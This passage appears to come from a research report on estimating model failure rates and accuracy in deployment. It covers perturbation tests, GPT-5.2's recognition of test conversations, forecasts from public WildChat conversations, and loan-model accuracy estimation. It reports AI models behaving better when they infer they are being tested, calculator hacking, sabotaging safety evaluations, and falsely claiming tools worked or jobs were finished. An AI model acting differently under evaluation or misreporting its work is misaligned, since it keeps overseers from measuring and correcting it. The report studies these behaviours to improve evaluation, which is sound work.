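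A direct experiment would start from a random sample of recent conversations. Testers could add typos to the users' messages, measure how much the failure rate rises, and compare that rise with the difference in failure rate between live messages with and without typos. They would have to compare similar requests, because people who make many typos may ask different questions from people who make few. Williams and colleagues didn't try this experiment.

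The finding about unfaithful environments applies to perturbation tests. If a test environment lacks the live browser tool, calculator hacking will be rare both before and after any edit to the prompt. The flip rate would then be low, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the model is stable.

### When a model recognizes a test

An artificial prompt can also mislead because a language model that infers it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real user. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of making this inference. They had a separate copy of the model classify each conversation as real use or a test, and they used two monitors to check the written reasoning of the copy that took part in the conversation. One monitor looked for statements that someone was testing the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and the other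 looked for any reasoning about graders or oversight.

| Material | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for gaming the grading | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
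| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The first column measures what the model can detect when asked, which is different from what it reasons about during a task. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every AIME problem as a test, but its reasoning rarely mentioned oversight when it solved them. The separate copy relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style wording or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The 26.8% for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one large set of tests about sabotaging safety evaluations, where the figure was 43.7%. In 10 of the other 14 sets, it was below 1%.

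To see how recognition can distort a perturbation test, let q be the share of inputs that the model recognizes as tests. Let r be its failure rate on those inputs and u its failure rate on the rest. The measured failure rate is

m = qr + (1 − q)u

Suppose a model misbehaves on 4% of the prompts it doesn't recognize as tests and 1% of those it does. If it recognizes 10% of the original test prompts, its overall misbehavior rate will be 3.7%. If an edit makes the prompts look artificial and the model recognizes 70% of the edited ones, the rate will be only 1.9%. The edit appears to cut misbehavior by about half, but it only made the test more obvious. In live use, where the model rarely mistakes a prompt for a test, the rate would be close to 4%.

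Test recognition matters most for behavior that a model can adjust to its audience, such as deception or compliance with a harmful request. A loan model can't recognize a test. Even for language models, a low recognition rate doesn't make a test accurate. The simulation's recognition rates were close to those in live use on all three measures, but it still underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold.

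### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by giving people free access to two older OpenAI models if they agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts of how often behaviors would occur in live use were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would show a behavior less often, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

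Sheahan and Carroll extended the comparison to five models and 19 behaviors. The WildChat rates correlated with the live rates at 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. An auditor could use these forecasts to tell common failures from very rare ones, but not to confirm that a rate is below a limit.

Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for six behaviors connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a job, were about 37 times those for the other behaviors. WildChat contains few such conversations, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. The 37-times figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for the eight misalignment behaviors, which include all six, unless they calculated the two averages differently.

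Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When the grading model had no access to it, the forecasts' average error for misalignment behaviors rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but forecasts for concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 real prompts from WildChat on 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long test scenarios, the rankings from the two tests had a correlation of 0.973. The correlation only compares the tests with each other, because the researchers had no live failure rates for the other companies' models. They suggest that both tests may mostly measure general quality, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about rare and serious failures.

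### Estimating live accuracy from deliberately corrupted data

A bank that has to wait years to learn who repaid needs a way to estimate its loan model's accuracy now. *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data* (2020) turns perturbation tests into such an estimate. *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data* (2020) relies on the fact that errors in the inputs often change the overall pattern of a model's outputs. BBVA's *PerformancePredictor*, a program based on the method from the Spanish bank, works as follows:

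1. Take held-out records with known outcomes and corrupt them in ways that might occur in use, for example by changing the scale of a column.
2. Run the model on each corrupted set, and record its accuracy and the percentiles of its outputs.
3. Train a second model, a random forest by default, to predict the accuracy from the percentiles.
4. Run the original model on live records, whose outcomes nobody knows yet, and give the percentiles of its outputs to the second model.

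The estimated accuracy â is therefore

â = g(Q₀, Q₅, Q₁₀, …, Q₁₀₀)

where g is the second model and Qₖ is the output below which k% of the model's outputs fall. Suppose that the median estimated risk of default is normally 4%. When the bank divides all incomes by 12 in its old records, the median rises to 30% and accuracy falls to 60%. If the median jumps to 30% in a later month, the second model will estimate an accuracy near 60%, and the bank can check whether a supplier has started sending monthly incomes.

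According to its abstract, the 2020 paper found that the method predicted performance reliably in most cases and that it beat several alternatives even when the data contained errors nobody had specified. *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box ML Models*, a poster by Redyuk, Rukat and colleagues on an early version, tested two models on three datasets with four kinds of error. The estimates were usually within about one percentage point of the true accuracy. But the researchers had introduced the errors themselves, and they left combinations of errors and unfamiliar kinds of error for later work. The result therefore shows that the model making the estimates can recognize the errors it trained on, but not that it can predict failures in live use.

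BBVA warns that, according to the paper, the method works well when users know in advance what kind of change to expect, but misses some drops in accuracy. The program can reduce the guesswork by comparing live records with the held-out ones and creating corruptions that match the differences. But it keeps the old outcomes for the corrupted records, so its estimate may be wrong when the customers themselves have changed, as in the music streaming example. Like any test that only reruns the model, it also can't detect a change in the link between applications and repayment.

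Monitoring the inputs alone raises false alarms when a change affects a feature that the model ignores, according to *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems* by Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues. They recommend methods that estimate the effect on the model, but found that many companies made little use of the available data-checking tools, partly because the tools needed too much manual work.

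### Later methods

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) tests whether artificially corrupted images can be used to learn how to predict a model's accuracy under natural shifts. It measures how much the model's average confidence and accuracy fall on corrupted images, then applies the relationship between the two to natural data. This worked better than the other methods tested. A corruption can therefore help show how confidence relates to accuracy, even if robustness to that corruption predicts little about robustness to a natural shift.

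Other methods don't need anyone to anticipate errors. The simplest takes a model's average confidence in its answers as an estimate of its accuracy:

â = (1/M) Σᵢ qᵢ

where M is the number of live inputs and qᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer to input i. Most neural networks are overconfident, so a tester first rescales the confidences until their average matches the true accuracy on held-out data. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, rescale each class of answer separately, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Their program, MOVAL, also combines several measures of confidence. In experiments on six tasks with 6,572 test settings, it reduced the estimation error by 43% for real-world classification, compared with earlier methods.

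A model that is confidently wrong will get a high performance estimate. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimates based only on the tested model become less reliable as the data shift away from the training data, and adds a large general-purpose model as an independent source of evidence. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) instead presents a method that learns from the measured accuracy of other models, paired with descriptions of how their test data differed from their training data.

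Leest and colleagues replace anticipated errors with errors that engineers have observed. Suppose the credit agency fails to respond for 20% of this month's applicants, and 30% of applicants are now self-employed. The bank can blank the credit score in a random 20% of its old applications, then give more weight to old applications from self-employed people until they make up 30% of the total. The estimated accuracy is

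â = Σᵢ wᵢ 1[f(x̂ᵢ) = yᵢ] / Σᵢ wᵢ

where x̂ᵢ is an old application with the fault reproduced, yᵢ is its known outcome and wᵢ is its weight. Running the same calculation without the blanks estimates how much accuracy the bank would gain by fixing the connection to the agency.

The researchers tested this on 12 standard datasets and three others, including one of American loans issued between 2007 and 2018. They used real differences between populations but simulated the faults, and in the main experiments they assumed that engineers had identified the faults. Reproducing both the fault and the change in population generally gave better estimates than reproducing only one.

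Weighted estimates are less reliable when the old data contain few relevant records. If only 1% of past applicants were self-employed, each would need a weight of 30, and ten people in a sample of 1,000 old applications would determine 30% of the estimate. Leest and colleagues limit weights to 5 in their main experiments, which here would reduce the self-employed applicants' share of the total weight to about 7%. The loan model's estimated accuracy at the new branch would then be about 89%, although its true accuracy is 79.4%.
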